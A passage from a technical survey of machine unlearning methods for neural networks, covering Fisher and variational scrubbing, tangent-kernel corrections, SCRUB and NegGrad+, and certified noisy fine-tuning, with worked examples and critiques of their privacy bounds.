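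Closeness is not sufficient either. Goel and colleagues prove that two linear networks can be arbitrarily close in both weights and test error and still differ greatly in fairness and in resistance to adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. The information bound depends on the distance between the weights relative to the noise, so a small gap is still easy to detect if the noise is even smaller.

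### The variational version

The Fisher matrix depends on gradients at a single point, which can mislead if the loss is very uneven nearby. The variational version of scrubbing finds the noise by trial instead. It repeatedly adds random noise to the original weights, measures the retained loss, and adjusts the amount of noise on each weight to minimise

expected retained loss with noise − λ × log(volume of the noise)

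The volume is the determinant of the noise's covariance matrix, which is the product of the variances when the noise on each weight is independent. The method therefore adds as much noise as it can in every direction without raising the retained loss too far. For one weight with a quadratic loss, the best variance is 2λ divided by the curvature. The F^(−½) noise that worked better in the Fisher experiments depends on curvature in the same way.

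The variational version finds noise that can be added to the weights with little harm to performance on the retain set, and relies on that noise to hide any remaining information about the forget set. Like Fisher scrubbing, it does not move the weights towards the retrained ones, and it does not use the forget set.

### How much information could remain

Golatkar and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the information left after scrubbing. They used two kinds of image classifier, All-CNN and a reduced ResNet-18, and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, which contains photographs of ten celebrities. The table gives the bounds in thousands of nats.

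| Data removed | All-CNN, Fisher | All-CNN, variational | ResNet, Fisher | ResNet, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 photographs of one celebrity | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| All photographs of one celebrity | 13.2 | 12.0 | 33.2 | 25.7 |
| 100 pictures of one CIFAR-10 class | 33.4 | 21.6 | 46.0 | 29.8 |
| A whole CIFAR-10 class | 458.1 | 371.5 | 235.4 | 234.8 |

These bounds are too large to rule out most of what an attacker would want to know. Identifying one of ten labels takes ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of information, so identifying the labels of 100 examples takes about 230 nats. Identifying which 100 of the 5,000 training pictures in a CIFAR-10 class someone had deleted would take about 490 nats, which is still less than the smallest bound.

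A bound of 33,400 nats does mean that the weights cannot hold exact copies of all 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. An uncompressed picture takes about 17,000 nats, so the bound leaves room for about two, while all 100 would take 1.7 million. Lossless compression does not come near the factor of 50 needed to fit them.

A useful privacy guarantee requires a far lower divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a divergence of 0.02 nats would guarantee that an attacker guessing whether a model is the scrubbed one or the reference, when both are equally likely, is right at most 55% of the time. A divergence of thousands of nats gives no useful guarantee.

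However, the true amount may be much smaller than the upper bound. The bound allows for an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and could simulate every possible run. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest studying more realistic readout functions. Raising λ can also lower the bounds, but it reduces accuracy. The bounds grow with the number of examples to forget.

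The bound also has two practical problems. The theory calls for an average over many random seeds, but the experiments used only one. More seriously, the formula contains the retrained weights. Researchers can retrain a small network to check their method, but a company that scrubs to avoid retraining could not calculate the bound for its own model. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* calls Fisher scrubbing an imperfect approach "without any guarantees", which is a fair description for a company in that position.

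Fisher scrubbing doesn't necessarily save time either. Kurmanji and colleagues found it slower than retraining, and report that Goel and colleagues had observed the same. This is probably because computing the Fisher matrix requires separate gradients for individual images and possible labels, whereas ordinary training handles a whole batch at once.

### Bringing back the shift with the tangent kernel

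A good estimate of the shift would leave a smaller difference for the noise to mask. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) gives a way to estimate the shift without the Hessian.

The Newton step has a basic problem in networks with more weights than the training data can determine. In the two-weight example, the retained gradient is zero. The Hessian also has a zero for the second weight, so it has no inverse and can't be used to find the value retraining would have given that weight.

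The answer depends on where training started, so the new method starts from there. It assumes that the network began from pretrained weights w₀ and moved only a little during fine-tuning on the full training set. Over such a short distance, each output is roughly a linear function of the weights:

output at w ≈ output at w₀ + (gradient of the output at w₀) · (w − w₀)

A linear model with a squared-error loss has an exact solution, so one can calculate the weights that training would reach with and without the forget set. The shift is the difference between the two. The calculation uses the neural tangent kernel, a table containing the dot product of the output gradients for every pair of training examples. Each entry shows how much a training step on one example would change the output for the other.

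In symbols, the shift for the linear model is

−P G (GᵀPG)⁻¹ r

The columns of G are the output gradients of the forgotten examples. The matrix P removes any part of these gradients that is a combination of the retained examples' gradients. The vector r is the difference between the forgotten examples' labels and what a linear model trained only on the retain set would predict for them.

We can check this by hand on the two-weight example, with w₀ = (0, 0). A linear model's output gradient is its input, so G is (1, 1) and the retained gradient is (1, 0). Removing the retained part of G leaves (0, 1). A model trained on the retained point predicts 1 for the forgotten point, whose label is 3, so r is 2. The shift is −2 × (0, 1), which takes the original weights (1, 2) to the retrained weights (1, 0). Because P removes the retained gradients, the shift leaves the linear model's predictions on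 the retain set unchanged.

For real networks, Golatkar and colleagues made weight decay pull towards the pretrained weights rather than towards zero, at a strength of 0.1 instead of the 0.0005 used in the first scrubbing experiments. This keeps the network where the linear approximation holds, but whoever trains the original model has to prepare for deletion in advance. They also found a better direction for the shift by calculating the gradients at the original weights instead of the pretrained ones.

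The linear model still underestimated how far training moves the weights. The correction uses the two endpoints calculated with the linear model and assumes that the real endpoints lie further out, at equal distances and angles. The four points form a trapezium with two equal sides, and the longer of the parallel sides gives the corrected shift.

After shifting the weights, the method adds Fisher noise, as before, to hide the remaining error. This noise can be smaller because the shifted weights are closer to the retrained ones.

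### Attackers who see the weights and attackers who see only outputs

The tangent-kernel work also distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the weights, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and observe outputs, for instance through a website. Because outputs are computed from the weights, a black-box attacker can never learn more than a white-box one.

The white-box bound compares the squared gap in the weights with the noise on the weights, and the black-box bound makes the same comparison for the outputs. A deep network may have millions of weights, but a limited number of queries returns only a limited number of outputs. Many different settings of the weights also give almost the same outputs. Golatkar and colleagues found that the black-box bound was orders of magnitude lower than the white-box bound at the same accuracy.

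How much a black-box attacker learns depends on the query. In the two-weight example, the input (1, 0) gives an output of 1 from both the original and the retrained model, so it reveals nothing about forgetting. The input (1, 1) gives 3 from the original and 1 from the retrained model. Golatkar and colleagues found that, in deep networks too, queries with pictures from the forget set could reveal more about that set than queries with other pictures. They also warn that an attacker could design inputs whose outputs barely respond to the noise, so that even a tiny difference in outputs would be informative. It is an open question whether unlimited queries would reveal as much as the weights.

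Golatkar and colleagues scrub the weights first and then ask how much the outputs still reveal. Changing only the outputs would be suppression, and the low black-box bound does not justify it.

### What the tangent-kernel experiments showed

The main experiments were very small. Golatkar and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on 500 pictures, 100 from each of five classes, and removed 25 pictures from one class. They ran these experiments on CIFAR-10 and the celebrity photographs, with further tests on TinyImageNet, and repeated each experiment three times.

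The tangent-kernel method came closer to the retrained networks than Fisher scrubbing did. Fisher scrubbing needed so much noise to achieve the same level of forgetting that it also damaged the network's performance on retained and test pictures. As the tangent-kernel method moved the weights in the direction it had calculated, outputs on the forget set approached those of the retrained network and were closest at the end of the shift, while outputs on the retain set hardly changed.

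*The Unseen Threat* reports a later comparison on 1,000 pictures in five classes, with half of one class to forget. The comparison used no pretraining, so it falls outside the conditions the scrubbing methods were designed for. Fisher scrubbing reduced test accuracy to 88.8%, compared with 94.8% for retraining. The tangent-kernel method kept test accuracy at 95.4%, the same as the original model's. Kurmanji and colleagues used pretraining and the 500-picture setting, but still found that the tangent-kernel method forgot poorly.

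The memory and computing time it needs also rise steeply with the number of retained pictures and classes. The kernel has a row and a column for every combination of retained picture and class. With 475 retained pictures and five classes, it has 2,375 rows and about 5.6 million entries. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and ten classes, it would have 500,000 rows and 250 billion entries, which would take up about a terabyte at four bytes each. The computing time grows with the number of entries times the number of weights. Golatkar and colleagues call the method "not yet scalable to production level", though they suggest that calculating the projection incrementally might help.

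### Making the loss quadratic from the start

A linear approximation of a nonlinear network always leaves some error. In *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020) conclude that the tangent-kernel approximation is not good enough to remove all the information. They instead use the linear model itself as the classifier.

They first train an ordinary network on core data that nobody will ask to delete. They then freeze its weights and add a second set, the user weights, which affect the output only linearly and are trained on the data that people may withdraw. With a squared-error loss and a penalty on large weights, the loss is quadratic in the user weights and has a single minimum, so the Newton step would be exact. Setting the user weights to zero deletes all the user data at once.

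The Hessian is still too large to store, so the method finds the step v by minimising ½vᵀBv − gᵀv. In the one-weight example this expression is 2v² − 2v, which is lowest at v = 0.5, the same Newton step as before. Ordinary training software can minimise the expression without building the matrix. Because the search stops before the exact minimum, the method adds a little noise to the result.

Each deletion request needed two or three passes through the data, compared with 50 for retraining. In the main tests, Golatkar and colleagues deleted 10% of the user data in ten separate requests. The networks were ResNet-50s, much larger than those in the earlier experiments, and before deletion they were about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuned networks.

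Plain fine-tuning on the retain set also worked in this model. The loss has only one minimum, so fine-tuning has to move the weights towards the retrained ones wherever it starts. But for the same number of steps, the calculated version gave lower test error and left less information about the removed data.

These advantages depend on having core data that will never need deleting. Kurmanji and colleagues object that many important applications, such as those using medical images, have no such dataset. The method also requires training the model in this form from the start, so it cannot remove data from an ordinary network that has already been trained. Golatkar and colleagues wrote that removing information directly and efficiently from ordinary deep networks "still remains an unsolved problem at large".

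## SCRUB: training a copy to disagree with the original model

SCRUB can start from any trained classifier. It needs no saved Hessian, tangent kernel or core dataset that will never change. Kurmanji and colleagues avoided these requirements by working on the network's outputs instead of calculating the weights that retraining would have produced.

SCRUB's set-up comes from knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher), usually so that a small network can replace a large one. In SCRUB, the teacher is the original model, whose weights stay fixed. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so it is already accurate on the retain set.

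### The objective

For a picture x, let d(x) be the KL divergence between the teacher's label probabilities and the student's. SCRUB changes the student's weights to minimise

α × (average d on the retain set) + γ × (average loss on the retain set) − (average d on the forget set)

The first term keeps the student's outputs close to the teacher's on retained pictures, including the small probabilities the teacher gives to wrong labels. The second is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which falls as the student gives the correct labels higher probability, regardless of the teacher's outputs. The third has a minus sign, so the student lowers the total loss by moving its outputs away from the teacher's on the forget set.

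The numbers α and γ set the strength of the first two terms. The forget term has no multiplier, so lowering both gives forgetting more weight. Kurmanji and colleagues first tried the forget term alone, but it also damaged accuracy on the retain set, so they added the agreement term. The ordinary loss protected that accuracy a little further, but sometimes lowered the forget error. The error on the retain set stayed low for all the values of α and γ they tried between 0.1 and 3.

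At the start, the forget term has no effect. The student is identical to the teacher, so d is at its minimum of 0, and its gradient is also 0. A small disturbance, for example from weight decay, is enough to separate the two networks, and the gradient then grows as they move apart.

### Why confident mistakes score best

Suppose the teacher gives a picture in the forget set a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". If the student is undecided, at 0.5 and 0.5, the disagreement is

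0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes and the student reverses them, the disagreement is about 1.76. If the student assigns 0.01 and 0.99 instead, the disagreement rises to about 3.82, and it has no upper limit. The objective therefore rewards a confident mistake more than uncertainty.

A model retrained without this cat might still recognise it, having learned from the other cats in the retain set, with probabilities of, say, 0.7 and 0.3. That answer scores only 0.12, so for an ordinary picture, the forget term pushes the student past the retrained model's answer. These confident mistakes can cause the Streisand effect by revealing which easy cats someone asked to remove.

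The overshoot can be large. When Kurmanji and colleagues used SCRUB to remove 100 pictures of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, the model's error on those pictures was 70%, compared with 30% for the retrained model. With their other network, All-CNN, the errors were 29% and 26%.

If the forget set is drawn at random, a model retrained without it should have about the same error on it as on the test set. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) prove in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is below 1.4% when 1,000 examples are forgotten. Pushing the forget error well above the test error therefore makes the network less like the retrained one.

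*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports similar evidence from language models. Forgetting worked better when the divergence from the original model on the forget set stayed moderate than when it was very small or very large. The paper concludes that maximising this divergence may not be an ideal objective.

An alternative is to give the student a target. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) takes held-out pictures with the same mix of classes as a batch of forgotten ones and averages the original model's predictions on them. It then trains the student to give that average on the forgotten batch. If held-out cats get an average of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", training doesn't push the student beyond those values. But all the pictures in a batch share one target. In a batch of half cats and half dogs, the method would pull every cat towards a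 probability of about 0.5 for "dog", which is not how a retrained model would treat it.

### The alternating schedule

Minimising all three terms at once made the loss oscillate, because moving away from the teacher on some pictures interferes with staying close to it on others. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore split the work into separate passes:

1. A forget pass (the "max-step") goes once through the forget set and raises d.
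2. A repair pass (the "min-step") goes once through the retain set and lowers the first two terms of the objective.
3. After a set number of such rounds, the forget passes stop and only repair passes continue.

Since the passes are separate, the balance between forgetting and repair also depends on how many updates each contains, which the batch sizes control. For the 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, the forget batches held 16 pictures and the retain batches 64, so one forget pass made 7 updates and the repair pass after it made about 620. This experiment used five passes of each kind. Across all their experiments, Kurmanji and colleagues used between 2 and 10 forget passes. They also found it crucial to reduce the learning rate during training to control the oscillation.

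They tested changes to the schedule. With only forget passes, the errors on retained and validation pictures rose along with the forget error. With too few forget passes, the forget error dropped again during repair, although the repair passes never use the forget set. Some of that drop could be legitimate generalisation from similar retained pictures, and some could come from traces of the forgotten pictures left in the weights. Leaving out the final repair passes also gave a worse balance. Yet six of the twelve settings they list have equal numbers of repair and forget passes, which seems to leave no extra repair passes for the end.

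Training stops when the error on the forget set has risen but the error on the retain set has not. This rule protects accuracy but sets no target for the forget error. "Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning" tuned the settings for a high forget error while keeping the retain and validation errors near the original model's.

Others have found the procedure hard to tune. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) used forget steps only in the first 200 of 1,000 steps and had to lower the learning rate because the original value was unstable. In *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024) used SCRUB to remove whole classes from ResNet-18 networks. Accuracy on the retained data was 99.98% on CIFAR-100 but 12.9% on CIFAR-10, little better than guessing. Kurmanji and colleagues had an error of only 0.5% on the retain set in a very similar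 CIFAR-10 experiment, so the collapse probably reflects the settings rather than the task, which suggests that settings that work in one experiment can fail badly in another.

The alternating schedule isn't specific to pictures. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses it as one of its baselines for language models.

### NegGrad+

Kurmanji and colleagues also proposed NegGrad+, a simpler method without a teacher. It continues training the original model on

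β × (average loss on the retain set) − (1 − β) × (average loss on the forget set)

where β is between 0 and 1. The older NegGrad used only the negative part. If β is too small, the forget term quickly takes over and training blows up, since cross-entropy has no upper limit either. In the experiments on the full datasets they set β to 0.9999, which leaves the forget set a weight of one in ten thousand.

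The forget terms of SCRUB and NegGrad+ are similar, though they look different. If the teacher is certain of the given label, d(x) reduces to minus the logarithm of the student's probability for that label, which is the cross-entropy loss. A network that has memorised its training data is nearly certain about most of it, so on those examples the two methods push in almost the same direction. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes SCRUB's forget step as raising the ordinary loss. Most of the practical difference must then come from the retain side, where SCRUB adds agreement with the teacher and separate repair passes.

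Raising the loss on forgotten data can also undo the effect of data that should stay. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give an example with four identical training points, two of which are to be forgotten. A model retrained without those two would still learn from the other two. But if a method lowers the loss on the retained pair and raises it on the forgotten pair with equal weight, the gradients cancel, and the model trains as if all four points were gone. The resulting classifier gets two of the twelve retained points in the example wrong, while a retrained one gets one wrong. They prove related results for logistic regression, where this kind of training can move the weights in the opposite direction from retraining. The theory covers objectives like NegGrad+ rather than SCRUB's exact schedule, but they expect SCRUB to face similar difficulties.

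### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

For privacy, the forget error should be only as high as a retrained model's, and the point of SCRUB is to avoid retraining. Kurmanji and colleagues estimate the right level from pictures that the network never trained on. They call this version SCRUB+R, for "rewind":

1. Collect held-out pictures with the same distribution as the forget set. If the forget set contains only cats, use only cats.
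2. Run SCRUB as usual and save a copy of the student after every pass through the data.
3. At the end, measure the student's error on the held-out pictures.
4. Go back to the saved copy whose forget error is closest to that number.

The reasoning is that by the end of training, the student has forgotten as much as it will. If it still labels unseen cats correctly, that ability must come from the retained data, so a retrained model would have it too.

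Rewinding matters most when the forget set is a small part of a class. The many remaining examples of that class help the network generalise well, so the target error is low and SCRUB is likely to overshoot it. If the whole class is forgotten, the target is near 100% and there is usually nothing to rewind. Rewinding also cannot help when the final forget error is too low. Kurmanji and colleagues report that this error is too low in some cases because their tuning stops the process early to protect accuracy.

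The held-out error that rewinding aims for may be too high, because pushing the student away from the teacher on forgotten cats could also raise its error on unseen cats above a retrained model's. In a CIFAR-100 test with 20 forgotten pictures, rewinding lowered the forget error from 29% to 23%, near the retrained model's 19.5%. With 10 pictures, it lowered the error only from 45% to 40%, while the retrained model's was 19%. The cause of this remaining gap is uncertain, because an error measured on ten pictures is noisy and there are only a few checkpoints to choose from.

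SCRUB can also match a retrained model on average without matching it on individual examples. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) tracked randomly chosen pictures while SCRUB ran on CIFAR-10 and found that the match to a retrained model got worse for many pictures in the forget set if SCRUB ran too long. The paper calls this the missing targets problem: each example has its own correct end point, which nobody knows without retraining. A single checkpoint can therefore be too early for an unusual picture and too late for an ordinary one.

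Neighbouring checkpoints can differ a lot, too. In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), the success of an attack on SCRUB fluctuated sharply between passes on one dataset. Alon and Dar chose the checkpoint by comparing the average loss on the forget set with that on validation images from the same classes, which is a more sensitive measure than the error. They also penalised any rise in the overall validation error. The loss takes confidence into account, so it can detect a student that makes the right number of mistakes but too confidently.

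### What SCRUB is meant to achieve, and at what cost

Kurmanji and colleagues judge forgetting by a different standard for each of three applications. For removing biases, they want the highest possible error on the forget set. For resolving confusion, the forget set contains all the training examples with labels swapped between two classes, and the model should stop confusing those classes on correctly labelled pictures. For user privacy, an attacker should be unable to tell forgotten examples from ones the model never saw. They use basic SCRUB for the first two applications and SCRUB+R for the third.

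Their main claim is that SCRUB is the most consistent of the tested methods across these goals, not that it wins every comparison. For bias removal, they counted a method as a top performer if its 95% confidence interval overlapped the best method's. This standard is lenient because most experiments had only three runs, which can produce wide intervals.

SCRUB ran about 2 to 8 times as fast as retraining, with the largest gain on CIFAR-10 (5.3 to 7.8 times) and a smaller one on the celebrity photographs (2.0 to 2.8 times). Ten passes of plain fine-tuning took longer than SCRUB in nearly every case. These figures cover a single run with settings already chosen. Even if a SCRUB run takes only an eighth as long as retraining, eight trial runs take as long as retraining once, and Alon and Dar searched 100 combinations of settings for each of their ResNets. A company could reuse good settings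 for later requests, but Kurmanji and colleagues changed the batch sizes and numbers of passes for different kinds of forget set.

"Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning" offers no formal guarantee that SCRUB removes the data's influence. It calls this an important limitation that may make SCRUB unsuitable for some uses, and recommends careful auditing in place of a guarantee.

All three terms of the objective depend only on the student's outputs. Their gradients reach every layer, so the internal features can change, but the objective doesn't require them to. A student could lower the forget term through suppression alone, keeping the original features of the forgotten pictures and changing only how the last layers use them. Unlike scrubbing, SCRUB adds no noise to the weights, so a high forget error doesn't limit how much information can still be recovered from the weights.

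## What can be proved about forgetting

Neither plain fine-tuning nor SCRUB has been proved to remove the forget set's influence, and the bounds for Fisher scrubbing are too large to guarantee much. Researchers who want a certificate for a deep network usually aim for (ε, δ)-unlearning, a definition modeled on differential privacy.

Let U be the weights that a forgetting method produces, and let R be the weights from a reference procedure that uses only the retain set. Both are random. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible weights and every choice of forget set,

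Pr[U in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in S] + δ

Pr[R in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U in S] + δ

No outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely under one procedure as under the other, apart from a small allowance δ. For example, the outcome S could be the set of all weights that make a network label a certain picture "bird". With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72, so if 20% of the reference networks give that label, between about 7% and 54% of the networks from the forgetting method may give it.

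ε also limits how often an attacker who sees one network can correctly guess which procedure produced it. If the two procedures are equally likely, the success rate is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), ignoring δ. This bound is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and over 99.99% for ε = 10.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, combine plain fine-tuning with the random noise used in scrubbing:

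1. Clip the original weights. If the weight vector is longer than C₀, scale it down to that length.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch from the retain set, clip it to length C₁, and take a step with learning rate γ.
3. Add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T noisy steps, then fine-tune normally on the retain set.

The normal fine-tuning at the end cannot weaken the guarantee, because it never uses the forget set. Unlike Fisher noise, this noise has the same variance for every weight.

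Theorem 4.1 gives an amount of noise that is enough for (ε, δ)-unlearning:

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

The proof compares two runs of the procedure, one starting from the original model and one from a retrained model. The second run is the reference, so the certificate guarantees closeness to a noisy retrained model but does not guarantee accuracy.

After clipping, both starting points are within C₀ of zero, so they are at most 2C₀ apart. A clipped gradient moves each run by at most γC₁, so one step can widen the gap by at most 2γC₁. Over T steps, the noise has to hide a gap of at most 2(C₀ + C₁γT). The proof divides this gap equally among the T noise additions. Hiding each share adds a term to the bound proportional to the square of the share divided by σ², much as in the scrubbing bound. Summing the T terms gives the form of the theorem.

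This argument works for any loss because clipping directly limits the drift between the two runs. Earlier certificates for nonconvex losses required the loss to be smooth, and most also required a bound on how fast its gradient can change, which is hard to calculate for a modern network. The original model can have been trained in any way, but the noisy steps must use plain gradient descent, without the memory of past gradients that many training programs keep.

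### A worked example

Suppose both clipping lengths are 1, ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001, so ln(1/δ) is about 11.5. For a given learning rate, the noise per step is lowest when the two terms in the brackets are equal. They are equal when γ = 1/T, which gives σ² ≈ 414/T.

| Noisy steps | Learning rate | Noise per step (standard deviation) | Noise added in total (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
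| 100 | 0.01 | 2.04 | 20.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.204 | 20.4 |

Using more steps reduces the noise per step but leaves the total unchanged, because the variances of independent noise add up. The simplest alternative, which clips the original weights and adds noise once, needs a standard deviation of only 9.7. Spreading the noise over many steps therefore helps only if something repairs the damage between steps.

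The clipped gradient steps can't do much of this repair here, because together they can move the weights a distance of at most 1, while the noise in a network with 20,000 weights moves them about 2,900. Most of the repair has to come from the normal fine-tuning at the end or from weight decay, which shrinks old noise along with everything else.

Theorem 4.1 has a second version for very strong weight decay, which removes more than half of every weight at each step. The gap between the two starting points then shrinks exponentially, so hardly any noise is needed. But decay this strong erases most of what the original model learned from the retain set.

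### The accuracy it reached

Koloskova and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training data, with stated values of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, their method brought a small network with 20,000 weights to 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 25 for the single dose of noise and 30 for retraining. To reach 40%, the three methods needed 10, 12 and 18 passes.

Freezing a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and training only a new three-layer classifier on top gave higher accuracy. This reached 85% on CIFAR-10 in 9 passes, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it took 32 passes to reach 60%, compared with 34 for retraining. The certificate covers the whole network only because the frozen layers never trained on the forget set. A classifier trained with differential privacy from the start stayed below 20% on CIFAR-100, even at ε = 50, because its noise has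 to grow with the number of examples that might be deleted together.

However, the noise levels in the paper's appendix look too low for ε = 1. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the two runs could be 0.36 apart before the single noisy step, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.255. For two Gaussian distributions with that gap and standard deviation, ε is about 6.6 at δ = 0.00001. Reaching ε = 1 would take about five times as much noise. Several other settings have the same ratio of gap to noise. The single-dose baseline does use the noise its formula requires for ε = 1, so the comparison between the two methods is uneven.

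It's also unclear how much the original model contributed to the savings. In one CIFAR-10 run, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining after about one pass of normal fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues suggest that some of the original training survived. But with the settings they give, weight decay halves the weights at every step, so less than a billionth of their original values remains after 30 steps. The head start more likely came from something else, perhaps noise that happened to give a good starting point for training.

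*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a general reason to expect certified noisy fine-tuning to be only a little faster than retraining. The proof behind the certificate covers any two starting points, including random weights. If noisy fine-tuning from the original model fails to reach a useful accuracy 10% of the time, then with ε = 1 the same procedure started from random weights would fail at most about 27% of the time. A fast certified method of this kind would therefore also be a fast way to train from scratch. The argument assumes that the number of steps is fixed in advance and that accepting a slightly lower success rate would not make retraining much faster.

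### Adding noise to one subspace at a time

The noise does more damage in larger networks. Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of normal fine-tuning.

The block-wise version splits the space of possible weight changes into k blocks of mutually perpendicular directions. It runs noisy fine-tuning in one block at a time while the others stay frozen. The privacy losses of the blocks add up, so each block gets only 1/k of the privacy budget, which by itself would multiply the noise variance by k. But a random block also contains only about 1/k of the squared gap between the two runs, which divides the variance by k again. The noise per weight therefore stays the same, but each addition of noise disturbs only one block.

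They also replace the worst-case starting gap of 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained weights. They estimate it by training ten pairs of networks, one with a forget set and one without, using the same random seeds and order of examples within each pair.

One test aimed to remove the influence of all examples of the digit 5 from a network with 4.36 million weights trained on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. With the estimated gap and ε = 75, test accuracy was 14.2% for standard noisy fine-tuning and 88.1% for the block-wise version, compared with 89.3% for retraining. On ViT-Tiny with four blocks and ε = 30, accuracy fell to 20.6% during the noisy steps but recovered to 89.3%. With ε = 50, it fell to 41.7% and recovered to 89.9%. Using up to 32 blocks changed the final accuracy by less than a percentage point.

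These results solve much of the accuracy problem, but the certificates are very weak. With ε = 30, an outcome can be ten trillion times as likely under one procedure as under the other, so the guarantee puts no practical limit on an attacker. The guarantee is even weaker in the ResNet-18 experiments, which used ε = 165,000.

The guarantee also depends on the estimated gap. Ten pairs of runs are too few to show that larger gaps occur less than once in 100,000 times, the failure rate that δ = 0.00001 suggests. If the true gap is twice the estimate, the part of ε that comes from the noise quadruples. Estimating the gap also takes several full training runs, so the method saves computation only if a company can reuse the estimate for many deletion requests.

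### Fitting the noise to the retain set

Differential privacy has to hide every training example, so its noise level generally can't depend on the data. Otherwise, the level itself could reveal something about them. A forgetting method doesn't need to hide the retain set, because the reference procedure also uses it. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) uses this difference to reduce the noise.

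They define retain sensitivity as the largest change in a result that adding up to m examples to the given retain set could cause. If the forget set has at most m examples, the certificate needs noise with a standard deviation of

retain sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Suppose someone publishes the median of a set of incomes between 0 and 1,000,000, and two people may later withdraw. In the worst dataset, about half the incomes are 0 and the rest are 1,000,000, so two people can move the median by 1,000,000. But if the retained incomes on either side of the median are each 100 away from it, adding two people can move it by at most 100, so the noise can be 10,000 times smaller with the same certificate.

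For trained models, the reduction in noise depends on the curvature of the loss. A penalty on large weights guarantees a minimum curvature λ for any dataset, but the loss on a particular retain set may have a higher minimum curvature, λ_R. Noise added directly to the trained weights then needs to be only λ/λ_R times as large as the worst-case bound. For a Newton step like the one in scrubbing, the factor is (λ/λ_R)³. If λ is 0.001 and λ_R is 0.01, the noise is 10 times smaller in the first case and 1,000 times smaller in the second.

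Heinzler and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on MNIST pictures compressed to between 15 and 50 numbers each. When the penalty was weak, worst-case noise made the classifier little better than guessing, while noise fitted to the retain set could bring it close to a retrained classifier.

These results for trained models require a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. Deep networks do not have such a loss. The method also needs the full retain set at the time of deletion, and Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to compute the sensitivity efficiently. The certificate also does not protect the people whose data remain, because the noise level can depend on their data.

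### Methods that use only the forget set

Some forgetting methods, especially for language models, do not use the retain set because it is so large. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit for one such method, gradient ascent, when the original model was trained in stages.

One theorem concerns linear models with more weights than training examples. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, with a penalty for moving far from the previous stage's weights, and end up with different weights. Gradient ascent on the squared loss of the forget set then makes their predictions diverge exponentially.

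A model with one weight shows why. Suppose the two training orders give weights of 1.0 and 1.2, and the forgotten example has an input of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient ascent adds 0.2 times the prediction error to the weight. The larger weight always gets the larger addition, so the gap between the weights grows by 20% per step, whatever the example's label. After 20 steps, the gap has grown from 0.2 to about 7.7, so at most one of the two models can be close to any given retrained model.

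The theorem applies only after enough steps, and gradient ascent on a squared loss eventually ruins a model. Practitioners normally stop much earlier, so Yu and colleagues tested shorter runs on five language models with between 1 and 14 billion weights. They trained each model on the same four datasets, placing the one to be forgotten first, second, third or last. In the two largest models, the order changed the effect of forgetting on mathematics accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Forgetting was usually slowest when the dataset to be forgotten came last. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent reduced the average log-probability of the unwanted answers by 14.9 when that dataset came first and by 2.9 when it came last.

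This result does not cover fine-tuning or SCRUB, because Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use the retain set. Training on retained examples can reduce the differences left by the order of training. In the one-weight model, an ordinary training step on a retained example with an input of 1 would shrink the gap by 20% instead of widening it.

These methods can still depend on the model's history. Plain fine-tuning leaves differences in place wherever the retained examples give no gradient, as the linear theorems showed. SCRUB's forget passes use only the forget set and could widen differences, which the repair passes would then have to reduce. It is still unknown which effect is stronger in a deep network.

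### Points near the forgotten examples

Another group of methods, similar to the masking methods that Ding and colleagues tested, gives the forget set random labels while fine-tuning on the retain set. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) prove that this can reproduce the retrained model's predictions on every retained example while leaving errors on other nearby points.

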